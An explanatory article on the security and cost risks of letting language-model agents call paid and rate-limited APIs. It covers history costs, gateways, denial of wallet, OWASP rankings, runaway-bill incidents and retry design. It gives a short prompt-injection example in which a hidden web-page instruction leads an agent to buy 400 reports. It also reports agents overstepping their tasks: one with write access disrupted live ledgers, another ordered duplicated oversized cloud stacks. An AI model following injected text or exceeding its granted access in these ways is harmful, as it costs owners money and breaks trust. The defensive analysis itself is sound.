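# Security and cost risks of giving language-model agents direct access to paid and rate-limited APIs

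## What it means for an agent to call a paid service directly

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and uses it to choose the next action. Companies use agents to write software, research markets and handle paperwork, and much of that work depends on outside services such as search engines, company registers and rented computers. An agent reaches a service through its API (application programming interface), the set of requests that the service accepts from other programs. Many APIs are metered, meaning that the owner charges per request, per machine-hour or per token. Tokens are the pieces of text that language models process. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates in its price list, *Pricing*, that one token is roughly four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word.

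Each request to a paid service carries a credential, usually an API key, that identifies the account to be charged. The key is a secret string, and anyone who copies it can use it. An agent has direct access when it, or the software that runs it, holds the real credential and calls the service with no independent check in between. This arrangement is the easiest to build, but it makes the size of the bill depend on choices the model makes while it runs. The agent may overspend, use up a shared allowance that colleagues needed, or do things with the account that nobody authorised. Someone may also steal the key.

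### One task, two bills

Suppose a purchasing manager types, "Find three suppliers of steel fasteners and check their credit." The message goes first to the agent host, the ordinary software that runs the agent. The host sends it to the model with standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model produces only text, so it cannot open a web page or query a database itself. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and gives its inputs, such as a credit-report function and a company's registration number.

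Who carries out the call depends on the tool. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which the customer's code runs before sending the result back to the model, from server tools, such as web search, which run on Anthropic's machines. The credit check in this example is a client tool, so the host calls the data service.

Many hosts connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its documentation describes an architecture in which the host enforces security policy, handles the user's authorisation decisions and keeps the full conversation, while each tool server receives only the information it needs. The host, or an intermediary it calls through, therefore has to enforce any limit on what the task may cost.

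The table follows one run, which is a single execution of the agent on one task from start to stop. The model is Claude Fable 5.2, which costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic also charges $10 per 1,000 web searches and estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens. The data service, its price of $4 a report and the other token counts are fictional. The calculations leave out the discount for input that the provider has recently processed.

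| Step | Input tokens | Output tokens | Model provider charges | Data service charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the request and asks for a web search | 2,000 | 200 | $0.034 | – |
| Model reads the search results and asks for three suppliers' pages | 5,200 | 200 | $0.050 | – |
| Model reads the pages and asks for three credit reports | 12,900 | 200 | $0.111 | $12.00 |
| Model reads the reports and writes its answer | 16,100 | 600 | $0.153 | – |
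| Whole run | 36,200 | 1,200 | $0.348 | $12.00 |

The input grows at every step because the model receives the earlier messages and results again, which is the main reason long runs cost more than people expect. In this short run, however, the model accounts for only 3 per cent of the cost. Two firms bill the company separately, so a dashboard that counted only tokens would miss the other 97 per cent.

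### Rate limits, quotas and budgets

Three kinds of limit might apply to those calls, and none is a substitute for the others. A rate limit caps calls or tokens per unit of time. A quota is a total allowance over a longer period, often shared by everyone on an account. A budget caps the money that a run, an agent, a user or an organisation may spend.

Suppose the fictional data service accepts 60 requests a minute and sells the company at most 1,000 reports a month, at $4 each. A bug makes the agent buy the same report every two seconds. That is 30 requests a minute, half the rate limit, so the service never rejects one. After 33 minutes, the agent has used up the month's quota and the company owes $4,000. The finance department, which uses the same account to vet customers, can't buy any reports until next month. A $50 limit on report spending per run would have stopped the agent after twelve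 purchases, in less than half a minute.

A spending budget for each run doesn't protect limits that all runs on an account share. Suppose the account has a quota of 1,000 reports and each run has a $50 budget. If 83 runs each buy twelve reports within budget, the next run can buy only four before the service refuses its requests, even though no run overspent or malfunctioned. Or suppose the service also offers free company-name lookups, and an agent sends a hundred of them in one second. The agent spends nothing and uses none of the report quota, but it breaks the rate limit, and the service may also refuse requests from other programs on the account.

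In the first case, the quota at least capped the loss, because every report had the same price and the service stopped selling at 1,000. A service that bills by usage has no such cap.

### The same task through a gateway

With direct access, the host carries out the third step of the supplier task by reading the data service's key from its settings, attaching it to each request and sending the requests. The service confirms that the key is valid and sells the reports. It has no record of what the manager asked for, so an order for three hundred reports looks as valid as an order for three. A developer should add a check to the host, but that check runs in the same program as the agent, so one bug or break-in can disable both.

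A gateway is a separate service that receives the agent's calls, checks them against rules, and either refuses them or adds the credential and forwards them. The host now has a virtual key, valid only at the gateway, instead of the real key. When the three requests arrive, the gateway looks up which agent the virtual key belongs to and checks that this agent may buy credit reports and that $12 fits within the $50. Then it adds the real key and forwards the requests. If the model had asked for three hundred reports, the gateway would have forwarded twelve requests and refused the rest. The host would have returned the refusals to the model as tool results. The model could then have tried something else, but the wording of a tool call does not affect how the gateway calculates spending.

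Complete mediation is the security principle that every request should be checked against policy. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends it for language-model applications. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* advises developers to have downstream systems authorise each request instead of relying on the model to judge what it may do.

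A gateway only applies rules, so if the model picks the wrong company and buys a useless report for $4, the purchase goes through because it is within policy. Monitoring is also limited for server tools such as web search. A gateway between the host and Anthropic can detect that a request makes web search available, but the searches happen on Anthropic's side, and the count comes back afterwards in the usage record.

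### How an agent differs from an ordinary program

Ordinary programs can also run up bills, for example through an endless loop. But a programmer who writes "for each of these three companies, buy a report" knows that the line costs $12, and a reviewer can work that out from the code. With an agent, the model determines the number of calls during the run. If the first supplier turns out to be a subsidiary, the model may buy a report on the parent company, then on two sister companies. Each purchase is defensible, but nobody planned the total. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a mismatch between local and global aims: the model selects its next tool from the state of the task, while the host holds the figure for spending so far. Unless the host supplies that figure, the model favors whatever looks like progress on the task.

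The text an agent reads can also change what it does. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, a report on OWASP's current guidance, defines prompt injection as input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. The input need not come from the user. One supplier's web page might include, in small grey type, an instruction to buy credit reports on all 400 of its affiliates. A conventional program would extract the address and phone number and ignore the rest. The agent host places the whole page in the model's input alongside the manager's request, and the model may follow the page's instruction and spend $1,600. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP advises assuming that some injected instruction will eventually succeed, and restricting what the model can do when that happens.

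Agents can also make calls too quickly for people to supervise. In the two-second loop, a single agent making one call at a time used up a month's quota in about the length of a lunch break. According to Anthropic's own testing, Claude Fable 5.2 can work for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents (agents that another agent starts and directs), or even more than a thousand. No one can read that many tool calls as they happen, let alone approve each one.

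Agents also tend to hold broader credentials than their tasks require, partly because nobody knows beforehand what a task will require. It is easiest to give the host the company's existing key. In the supplier example, that key might also allow the agent to subscribe to monthly monitoring or download every report that colleagues have ever ordered. A spending limit does little to prevent the downloads, since they are free. It also does not prevent theft of the key, and a thief who has the real key can call the service from anywhere, bypassing both the agent and the company's gateway.

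### Denial of wallet and OWASP's categories

In a denial-of-wallet attack, an attacker makes a victim pay for useless work. The term comes from serverless computing, in which a cloud provider runs a customer's code on demand, adds capacity automatically and charges for the running time. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021), in *Denial of Wallet*, defined the attack as the "intentional mass, and continual, invocation of serverless functions" that exhausts the victim's finances. A flood of requests that would knock an ordinary website offline leaves a serverless one working, but its owner pays for the computing time the requests use. Kelly and colleagues credit one of the earliest published uses of the term to an OWASP report on serverless security, and mention older names such as "denial of capital". Dorsett, Mann and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in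 Serverless Architectures*, trace the idea to "economic denial of sustainability", a term from 2008 for attacks that exploit automatic scaling in the cloud.

Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded attack and relied on simulations. Four years later, Dorsett and colleagues still found few detailed reports, which they attributed to cloud providers and companies not disclosing such incidents.

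Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to agents, but change who sends the requests. In the serverless version, an outsider calls the victim's functions. Here, the attacker controls the results of a tool the victim has already approved, and returns padded but plausible content that leads the agent to call again. The victim's agent makes these calls with the victim's credentials, so the attacker does not need to steal a key or break into the host. Zhang and colleagues do not estimate how often this happens outside the laboratory.

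Kelly and colleagues pointed out that a cap on requests turns denial of wallet back into denial of service, because legitimate users run into the same cap. An agent's budget has the same effect. It stops the cost from rising further, but an attacker can use it up, and then the manager never gets the credit checks. For most owners a stopped task is much better than a bill that keeps rising, but a budget shared by many users lets an attacker stop all of their tasks at once.

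OWASP covers these problems in its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranking of security risks whose latest edition appeared in August 2026. Excessive agency, which ranks third, covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output. OWASP attributes it to excessive functions, permissions and autonomy. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. Infosecurity Magazine reports that unbounded consumption, the excessive and uncontrolled use of a model, rose from tenth place to sixth. Its consequences include outages and unsustainable costs. Prompt injection remains first, although it would have missed the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to block it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases.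 That may well be right, but it means the top ranking reflects practitioners' judgement more than a count of harm.

The two cost-related categories also divide the costs of the supplier task. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* defines the problem as excessive inferences, meaning excessive use of the model itself. Read literally, this definition covers the 35 cents on the model provider's bill. The $12 for credit reports and the $4,000 from the runaway loop come from tool calls, so they fit better under excessive agency.

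## How a run comes to cost far more than planned

An agent can run up a large bill without anyone attacking it. Part of the cost comes from its input, which grew at every step of the supplier task and grows much larger in a long run. The rest comes from faults, such as getting stuck in a loop or ordering machines far bigger than the job needs.

### Paying for the same history again

The earlier messages and tool results that the host keeps sending are the run's retained history. Suppose a run opens with a prompt of P tokens, which holds the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request. Each call then adds T tokens, mostly tool results. The first call sends P tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and the Nth P + (N − 1)T. The total input of N calls is therefore

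N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T

The starting prompt contributes N·P, which grows in proportion to the number of calls. The history's contribution grows roughly with the square of that number, because the customer pays for each result again on every later call. In *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*, a guide from the database company Upstash, Oz likewise writes that the bill grows with the square of the session's length.

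Suppose an agent starts with a 5,000-token prompt, each call adds 1,000 tokens to the history, and every call resends both the prompt and the history. A run of 50 calls processes 1.475 million input tokens, of which 250,000 are the starting prompt and 1.225 million are history. A run of 500 calls processes 127.25 million, about 86 times as many. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, the short run costs $11.80 and the long one $1,018, excluding output charges.

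Most of that money is spent late in the run. The first call costs 4 cents and the five-hundredth costs $4.03. The last fifty calls of the long run cost $191.80, about sixteen times as much as the first fifty. An agent stuck in a loop therefore costs more per minute the longer it stays there.

Real tool results vary in size, and one large result early in a run can cost more than the rest of the run. Anthropic estimates that a 500-kilobyte PDF of a research paper is about 125,000 tokens. If the agent opens such a paper at the tenth call of the fifty-call run, the host sends it again on each of the remaining forty calls. That adds 5 million tokens, or $40, to a run that would otherwise have cost $11.80. This risk is reason enough to use the setting in Anthropic's web-fetching tool that caps the length of a fetched document.

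Some providers, including OpenAI, also charge more per token once a prompt is long, though Anthropic does not on its recent models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model costs $10 per million input tokens, or $20 when the prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. In the example, the prompt passes that length at call 269. At these prices, 50 calls would cost $14.75 and 500 calls about $2,174, so ten times the calls would cost 147 times as much.

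### What caching and summaries change

Providers offer prompt caching, in which they store the processed beginning of a prompt for a short time and charge less when the next call begins with the same text. On Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache, a fortieth of the normal input price. Storing new text costs 1.25 times the normal price for a cache that lasts five minutes and twice the normal price for one that lasts an hour.

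In the 500-call run, each call reads the old history from the cache and stores only the newest thousand tokens. Over the run, the host stores 504,000 tokens for $5.04 and reads 126.7 million for $25.35. The total is about $30 instead of $1,018.

That is a saving of 97 per cent, but ten times as many calls still cost 37 times as much. The saving disappears if every tool takes six minutes to answer, because the five-minute cache expires before each new call and the host pays the higher storage price for the entire history each time. The run then costs $1,272.50, more than it would with no caching. With the one-hour cache it would cost about $33. A host that writes the current time at the top of every prompt creates the same problem, because no call then begins with the same text as the one before.

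Alternatively, the host can shorten the history. When the history reaches a set length, the host asks the model for a summary and sends that in place of the older messages, which developers call compaction. Suppose the host does this every 50 calls, and each 2,000-token summary replaces the previous one. The 500-call run then processes about 16 million input tokens and costs about $130 without caching, including the cost of writing the summaries. This is only eleven times the cost of a 50-call run.

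| Arrangement (Claude Fable 5.2) | 50 calls | 500 calls | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no caching | $11.80 | $1,018.00 | 86 times |
| Full history, five-minute cache, quick tools | $0.82 | $30.39 | 37 times |
| Full history, five-minute cache, every call too late | $14.75 | $1,272.50 | 86 times |
| Summary every 50 calls, no caching | $11.80 | $130.01 | 11 times |

Caching is the cheaper remedy at these prices, but only summaries change how fast the cost grows. However, a summary may leave out that the agent has already bought a report or that a method has already failed, and the agent may then buy the report or try the method again.

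Cost also depends on when the host summarises the session. *The 272K Tripwire* (Vaughan, 2026), a personal blog post, describes an example in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With the model GPT-5.6 Sol, once a session passed 272,000 tokens, every call cost double until the next summary. OpenAI then lowered the usable length in Codex to 258,400 tokens. By default, Codex now summarises before the higher price applies, but sessions can keep about 27 per cent less history than before.

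### Errors that look like progress

When a conventional program gets an error, it usually stops or repeats the request a fixed number of times. A language-model agent uses the error message to try something different. This is often useful. If a search returns nothing because a name is misspelt, for example, the agent corrects the spelling and carries on. But when the agent can't fix the fault, it may keep trying, because each attempt returns slightly different text that can look like progress. An ordinary retry limit may never apply, because it counts repeats of the same request and each of the agent's requests is slightly different.

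A failed tool call also costs money, even when the tool is free. Anthropic does not charge for a web search that ends in an error, but the model still has to process the error along with the run's history. At the hundredth call of the example run, without caching, this costs 83 cents.

An accounting agent at a global financial-services company got stuck in such a loop. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, reported the case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), and Pogorelec (2026) covered it in the trade press in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. The details here follow Churchill (2026), *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, a retelling by the head of a small firm that runs its own agents.

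The unnamed company had assigned the agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger and had given it permission to read and change internal billing databases. The agent found a record with a corrupted null value (a null normally marks a field as empty) and called a formatting tool to deal with it, but the tool failed. The agent then tried and failed repeatedly to work out a correction, without stopping or asking for help. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 expensive API calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

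Those figures come to more than four calls a second and roughly $3.30 a call. An agent that waits for the model's answer before each new call could hardly go that fast, so the loop probably had many calls running at once. The price per call is also high enough to pay for a prompt of about 400,000 tokens on Claude Fable 5.2. A long history may partly explain it, but Churchill does not say which service charged the money.

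If the host had set the record aside for a person after three failed attempts, the loop that followed the formatting tool's failure would have cost about $10 at the average price. Such a rule has to count every failure on a record, because the agent may have changed its call each time, and a count of identical calls would then have stayed at one.

Churchill argues instead for a hard ceiling that the host checks before every billable call, and imagines it stopping this agent at about the two-hundredth call, or some $670 at the average price. The ceiling is cruder here because it stops the whole job, while setting one record aside lets the agent go on with the rest of the ledger. But a failure count can't stop a loop in which every call succeeds, so a careful developer would want both. Neither rule would have fully protected the live transactions, because an agent with write access can damage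 them on its first attempt. Churchill points out that the agent only needed to read the ledger and propose changes.

Sometimes the loop is in a program that the agent has written. A user of Google AI Studio, which has an agent that builds apps on request, described such a case on Google's developer forum in *Unexpected Billing due to Infinite Loop Code Generated by Google AI Studio*. The finished code called Google's Gemini model inside a loop whose exit condition was never met. The user ran it in early June 2026 and asked for a refund of a "very high" charge, without giving the amount. A limit on the key or account that the program used would have helped, but a limit on the agent's own calls would not, because the calls came from the program.

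The host can also cause overspending. In *GPT-5.6*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a Codex user reported that the software used up an entire usage allowance one day in late July and produced nothing. The user's logs showed about 25,660 model and API calls in roughly sixteen hours but no finished images, which the stuck sessions were waiting for. One session had started 76 times. The host had compacted histories 399 times in a day, including 13 or 14 times within a minute in some sessions.

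The user concluded that the software kept restarting and could not hold a stable history. This is one customer's reading of the logs, but the user also corrected an error that had overstated the problem. The post had first described 9.31 billion tokens as billed, when 97.9 per cent of them were cached history that the software had resent. The logs contained no quota or rate-limit errors, so a monitor that checked only for errors would have missed the problem. A rule that stopped any session after, say, a hundred calls without a result would have caught it early. Instructions to the model would not have helped, because the restarts came from the software running it.

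### Agents that give each other work

Two agents can keep giving each other work without either encountering an error. Suppose one agent drafts a contract and another is instructed to find improvements. The reviewer suggests changes, and the drafter, which is instructed to act on comments, sends back a new version for review. Each exchange looks like normal work, and neither agent has a reason to stop.

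If each message is 1,000 tokens long, both agents keep both sides of the exchange in their history, and each starts from a 5,000-token prompt, 250 rounds without caching cost about $1,016 in input on Claude Fable 5.2. That is almost exactly what one agent making 500 calls would cost. A limit of 300 calls per agent would not have stopped the exchange, because each agent made only 250. A counter that sent the contract to a person after five rounds would have ended it for less than a dollar.

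The widely repeated story of agents running up $47,000 in a loop is poorly sourced. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study from the data-security company Cyera, uses the figure to show what budgets could save, but names no victim, date or document. The sum seems possible given the arithmetic above, but that isn't evidence that the incident happened.

Costs can also multiply when an agent starts sub-agents to share the work, but sharing the work can instead reduce them. By the retained-history formula, splitting 500 calls evenly among ten agents costs $118 in total, compared with $1,018 for one agent making them all, because each of the ten starts with a short history. Oz lists sub-agents among the ways to cut costs.

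The saving depends on the work dividing cleanly, which it often doesn't. Each sub-agent needs the background to the task, and several may read the same files. In *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off*, Vaughan (2026) estimates that a standard Codex session uses 50,000 to 150,000 tokens, and that a session with four sub-agents on the same task uses 300,000 to 900,000. Vaughan describes this as a six- to twelve-fold increase, though the figures show a six-fold increase at both ends of the range. Vaughan also estimates that, on one subscription, five to ten tasks with sub-agents can use up an allowance that would otherwise cover 75 to 400 ordinary tasks.

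The cost grows faster if sub-agents can start sub-agents of their own. Suppose each agent starts four. After three generations, there are 4 + 16 + 64 sub-agents, or 85 agents including the original. If each makes fifty calls costing $11.80 in total, the task costs about $1,003. Two more generations bring the total to 1,365 agents and about $16,100. No agent exceeds four sub-agents or fifty calls, so per-agent limits at those levels would not reduce the cost. The host has to cap both the number of generations and the total number of agents.

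### Machines that go on charging

Unlike a tool call that buys a credit report, one that rents a machine keeps adding charges until someone shuts the machine down, even if the agent has stopped. Suppose an agent orders five machines at $2 an hour each, sees no confirmation, and keeps resending the order until it has placed it ten times. Many harmless tasks need more than ten calls, but the owner is now paying $100 an hour for fifty machines, including overnight, and the agent may have lost track of forty-five of them.

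Cloud templates make this mistake easy. A template is a file that lists machines, network connections and other resources, and the provider builds everything on the list when a customer applies it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a template service, CloudFormation, and calls each set of resources it builds a "stack". Applying a template to an existing stack updates that stack, but using it to create a new stack builds everything again.

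In May 2026, an agent cost its operator far more than planned while trying to survey DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise the routing methods used on the internet's main links. Lan Tian (2026) describes the incident from the network's side in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. On 9 May, an account named JertLinc3522 opened a request in the system where members register. It introduced itself as a friendly AI agent whose user wanted it to join the network and build an index of it. It asked an administrator to create the necessary entries, saying that its instructions did not allow it to write code in repositories. It also said it had until the following week, when the AWS key its user had given it would expire. Members told it to read the registration guide and closed the request.

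InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes an agent whose operator had given it full access to an AWS account. The agent planned to scan the DN42 network at 20 gigabits a second, with spare capacity in case something failed. Its plan called for five large machines, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit connection, as well as load balancers (which spread traffic between machines) and functions that run on demand. This was far more capacity than the job needed, since most DN42 members run their part of the network on small rented servers. The agent then applied its CloudFormation template repeatedly, duplicating the whole stack each time.

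The operator found out roughly a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS's cost figures can lag by up to 24 hours, so the charge came before any useful warning. AWS later agreed to reduce the bill to $1,894. DN42 members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

The evidence for some of this is weak. Lan Tian watched from the network and had no access to the AWS account, so the amounts presumably come from what the operator told others. One member suspected early on that the request was a scam and not the work of an agent. Lan Tian also describes members who tried to waste the agent's outgoing traffic and trap it in pages built to keep bots busy, which may have added to the bill. But the agent itself chose the machines and placed the repeated orders.

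The simplest rule is for the host or a gateway to check whether a run already has a stack before creating one, and to refuse to create another. That would have prevented the copies, though the first five machines would have kept incurring charges. A limit on machine size would have applied one step earlier, at the original order. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends such a limit to reduce the damage an agent can do. The number of machines needs a limit as well, since an agent in a loop can order a thousand small ones.

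The operator concluded instead that the next attempt would need a better agent. A more capable model might well have chosen one small server. But it would still have had an unrestricted account, and its next odd decision could have cost as much.

A run can also cost too much because it uses a stronger or faster model than the task needs. The fifty-call run that costs $11.80 in input on Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $1.48 on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, if the task is easy enough for it. Fable 5.2's fast mode doubles the price to $23.60. A host that sends every request to the strongest model at the highest speed pays about sixteen times more than necessary for simple work, even though no single call looks like a mistake.

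### A balance that refills itself

Many AI services let customers pay in advance. A prepaid balance limits spending because calls stop when the money runs out. Automatic top-ups keep a working service from going down for lack of credit, but they also remove that limit, so a fault can run up charges to the limit of the card.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, spent a weekend working with Claude on a coding project, partly from his phone. At dinner, he checked his usage and found that it had cost him $1,000. His account automatically added another $1,000 whenever the balance ran out, and he was exempt from the spending limits that applied to many of his staff. He blamed the waste on the choice of model and on unfocused conversations, and said that the agent's own mistakes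 often used up the money.

This annoyed Jenkins, but a loop as fast as the one in the accounting case would have emptied a $1,000 balance about every 72 seconds, and the account would have refilled each time. A cap on the number of top-ups per day keeps most of the convenience and limits the loss to a known sum.

Slow waste can cost more than a fast loop because it doesn't look urgent. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, reports that Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million on Claude for coding tasks, and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. That is about $12,000 a day. A three-person firm would notice this at once, but it is easy to miss in the accounts of a company as large as Amazon. Separate totals for each project would reveal such waste, which might be too small to trigger a company-wide alert.

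### How common these cases are

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often this happens. The closest is a study by Halamish and Tokarev, who collected 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, using the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers and discussion threads. They used a Claude model to clean and group the records, then reviewed them by hand. They judged 344 to be relevant to companies, and in 188 of those an AI system caused harm in a company's live systems with no attacker involved.

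It is unclear how many of the cases involved money, because the study's chart shows 10 cases of financial harm and its text gives 19. The text is probably more reliable, since its counts for the four types of real-world damage add up to the stated total of 137, while the chart's add up to 138. However, the study's three main categories total 218 cases, more than the 188 it describes, so they either overlap or cover a wider set. Taken at face value, the counts of 10 and 19 put financial harm at between 5 and 10 per cent of the cases without an attacker. Runaway bills are only part of that category, which also includes trading agents that lost their owners' capital. Deleted data and code were far more common, with 65 cases in the text and 69 in the chart.

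The number of reported cases seems to be rising. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 from January to November 2025 and a jump from December, which they attribute to companies letting coding agents act unattended. That is a reasonable explanation, but more people were also using agents by then, and more were looking out for failures. Without the number of runs, a rising count is weak evidence that any given run has become riskier. The count also leans towards dramatic incidents such as deleted databases, as the researchers acknowledge, because these make the news. A run that costs $300 instead of $3 usually appears only on an invoice or, at most, in a refund request.

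Surveys suggest that overspending on AI in general is common. Lichtenberg cites one by WitnessAI, a company that sells controls for AI use, in which 68 per cent of US companies said that at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year, and a third said this happened mostly or always. Lichtenberg also repeats reports that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding within four months, and that Amazon spent $500 million on AI in one month after giving staff access without caps. Those sums appear to reflect heavy use by many employees more than any single faulty run. Bad forecasting may explain some of the overspending. Lichtenberg quotes the research firm Gartner, which estimates that an agent uses 5 to 30 times as many tokens as an ordinary chatbot exchange, so a company that budgets from its experience with chatbots will overspend even if every agent works as intended.

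## Calling rate-limited services without flooding them

A service may reject a valid call because the caller has sent too many. If the agent host waits before trying again, the rejection delays the work by a few seconds. If the agent keeps repeating the call, it can get stuck in the same kind of loop as the accounting agent, and it slows the service for everyone else.

### How services count calls

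A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket, which the Claude API uses, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*. The bucket holds at most B tokens and gains r tokens a second until it is full. Each call removes one token, and the service refuses calls while the bucket is empty. These tokens are permits to make a call and have nothing to do with tokens of text. A client that starts with a full bucket can make at most

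B + r·t

calls in t seconds.

If a rate limit allows a burst of B = 20 calls and then r = 2 calls a second, an agent can make 140 calls in the first minute and 20 + 2 × 3,600 = 7,220 in the first hour. At one cent a call, an agent that stays within the limit can still spend $72.20 in the first hour and $1,728.20 in the first day.

Real limits are even looser. On its lowest standard tier, Anthropic allows 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute for Claude Fable 5.2. Using all of them would cost $8 a minute at list prices, or $480 an hour. An agent could spend even more, because text read from the cache costs money but doesn't count towards the input limit. The separate monthly spending cap of $500 would stop a runaway agent on this tier after about an hour.

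An agent can also hit a rate limit while its average use is low. A service may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, so ten simultaneous calls can exceed it. Anthropic also limits how fast a customer's token use may grow from one minute to the next. An agent that suddenly starts fifty sub-agents may therefore have requests refused even while its use is well below the ordinary limit.

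### What a refusal looks like

*Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines status code 429, "Too Many Requests", which a web service can return to callers that exceed its rate limit. The response may include a Retry-After header, which gives the time to wait before trying again. Services can choose how they count requests and identify callers. They may also drop connections instead of answering, so an agent that floods a service may see what looks like a network fault.

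Many services report the remaining allowance in the headers of each response, which lets a host slow down before the service refuses a request. The names and meanings of these headers vary. Polli, Martínez Ruiz and Miller (2026), in *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, propose a common format, still a draft, in which "r=50;t=30" means that the client may use up to 50 more units in the next 30 seconds. They caution that a positive allowance doesn't guarantee that the service will accept the next request. If a response also contains a Retry-After header, the client must follow that header instead.

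Anthropic also sends a 429 error when a customer reaches the monthly spending cap for its tier. That response has no Retry-After header, and retries fail until the next month begins or Anthropic raises the cap. A separate error code in the response identifies the cause, but a host that checks only for the 429 status could keep retrying for weeks.

### Why code should do the waiting

Suppose the service rejects a call with an instruction to wait 30 seconds. Ordinary code can wait at no cost. If the host passes the rejection to the model instead, the model will probably write another tool call within a few seconds, because it can't pause unless the host gives it a tool for waiting. At one attempt every three seconds, it makes ten more calls within the 30 seconds. If this starts at the hundredth call of the earlier example run, the ten attempts cost about $8.70 in model input without caching.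 They may also use up more of the allowance, because some services count rejected calls.

A model's decision to retry can also depend on irrelevant details, such as the order in which its options are listed. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a tool call that had timed out and a list of possible responses. When "retry" came first in the list, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose it 17 to 27 percentage points less often. Most of the difference came from two of the four tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks.

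In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services. After clear errors such as a 429, agents in only 0.4 per cent of episodes repeated an action that had already taken effect. When code handled retries for 429 and 503 (service temporarily unavailable) errors, the agents did about as well as before and used about 5 per cent fewer tokens. The evidence doesn't show that models misunderstand rate limits, so the better reasons for using code are cost and coordination. An agent can't see what other agents are sending to the same service, even if it understands why its own request was refused.

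Choosing a bigger model may not help much either. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) reports 1,350 test runs with two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model. When tools failed, the larger model did not retain a larger share of its normal performance than the smaller one, and some evidence suggested that error handling in the surrounding software mattered more. Both models came from one family, so the findings may not apply to others.

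When the code gives up on a call, it should return a clear failure message to the model. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents on 120 scenarios with faulty tools. The best agent passed 105 and the weakest passed 77. When agents failed, it was usually because they confidently used a wrong result. If the host returned an empty list for a refused supplier search, the agent might report that no suppliers exist.

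### Which errors to retry, and how long to wait

AWS's *Retry behavior* divides failures into three classes. Transient errors, such as a dropped connection, often clear within milliseconds. Throttling errors occur when the service is limiting the caller, and they take longer to clear. Other errors, such as a denied permission, will recur no matter how often the client retries. The table adapts these classes to an agent host.

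| What the host receives | What it should do |
|---|---|
| 429 with Retry-After | Wait at least that long, then retry |
| 429 for a spending cap | Stop and tell a person |
| 500, 502, 503 or 504, or a dropped connection, when reading data | Retry a few times with growing delays |
| Malformed request, denied permission or missing record | Don't repeat it; return the error to the model |
| Timeout or server error on a payment or order | Retry only with the same idempotency key (explained below); otherwise check or ask a person |

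Status codes are only a first guide. AWS sometimes reports a timeout under code 400, which normally means that the request itself is wrong, and its client libraries read the more specific error name first. (A client library is ready-made code for calling a service.)

When the service doesn't specify a delay, the usual method is exponential backoff, in which the maximum wait doubles after each failure. AWS's libraries calculate

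delay = random(0, 1) × min(20 seconds, base × 2ⁿ)

where n is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second and so on. The base is 0.05 seconds for transient errors and 1 second for throttling. A throttled call therefore waits up to 1 second, then up to 2, 4, 8 and 16, and never more than 20. On average it waits half the maximum.

Adding a random amount to each retry delay, called jitter, keeps clients from retrying at the same time. If a thousand agents get an error at the same moment and each waits exactly one second, the service receives a thousand simultaneous retries. A Retry-After header can cause the same problem, as Polli and colleagues point out, because many clients may retry at the moment it specifies. A host should therefore add a short random delay to the specified time. If the header specifies an hour's wait, it makes more sense to save the task and release the agent than to keep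 the run open.

Every call also needs a maximum number of attempts. AWS sets the default at three, including the first. This limit applies to each call separately, so it doesn't stop an agent that keeps varying its calls. AWS's libraries also keep a retry quota, another token bucket that starts with 500 tokens. Each retry after a transient error uses 14, so about 35 failed retries empty it. Successful calls refill it. Customers currently have to switch on this version of the retry rules. The quota usually covers only one copy of the client library, so ten agents in separate processes would have ten quotas.

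### How retries multiply

Retry rules that are sensible on their own can be harmful when combined. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a book chapter on keeping large services running, gives the example of three software layers that each make up to four attempts. If the database at the bottom keeps failing, one user request becomes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 database calls.

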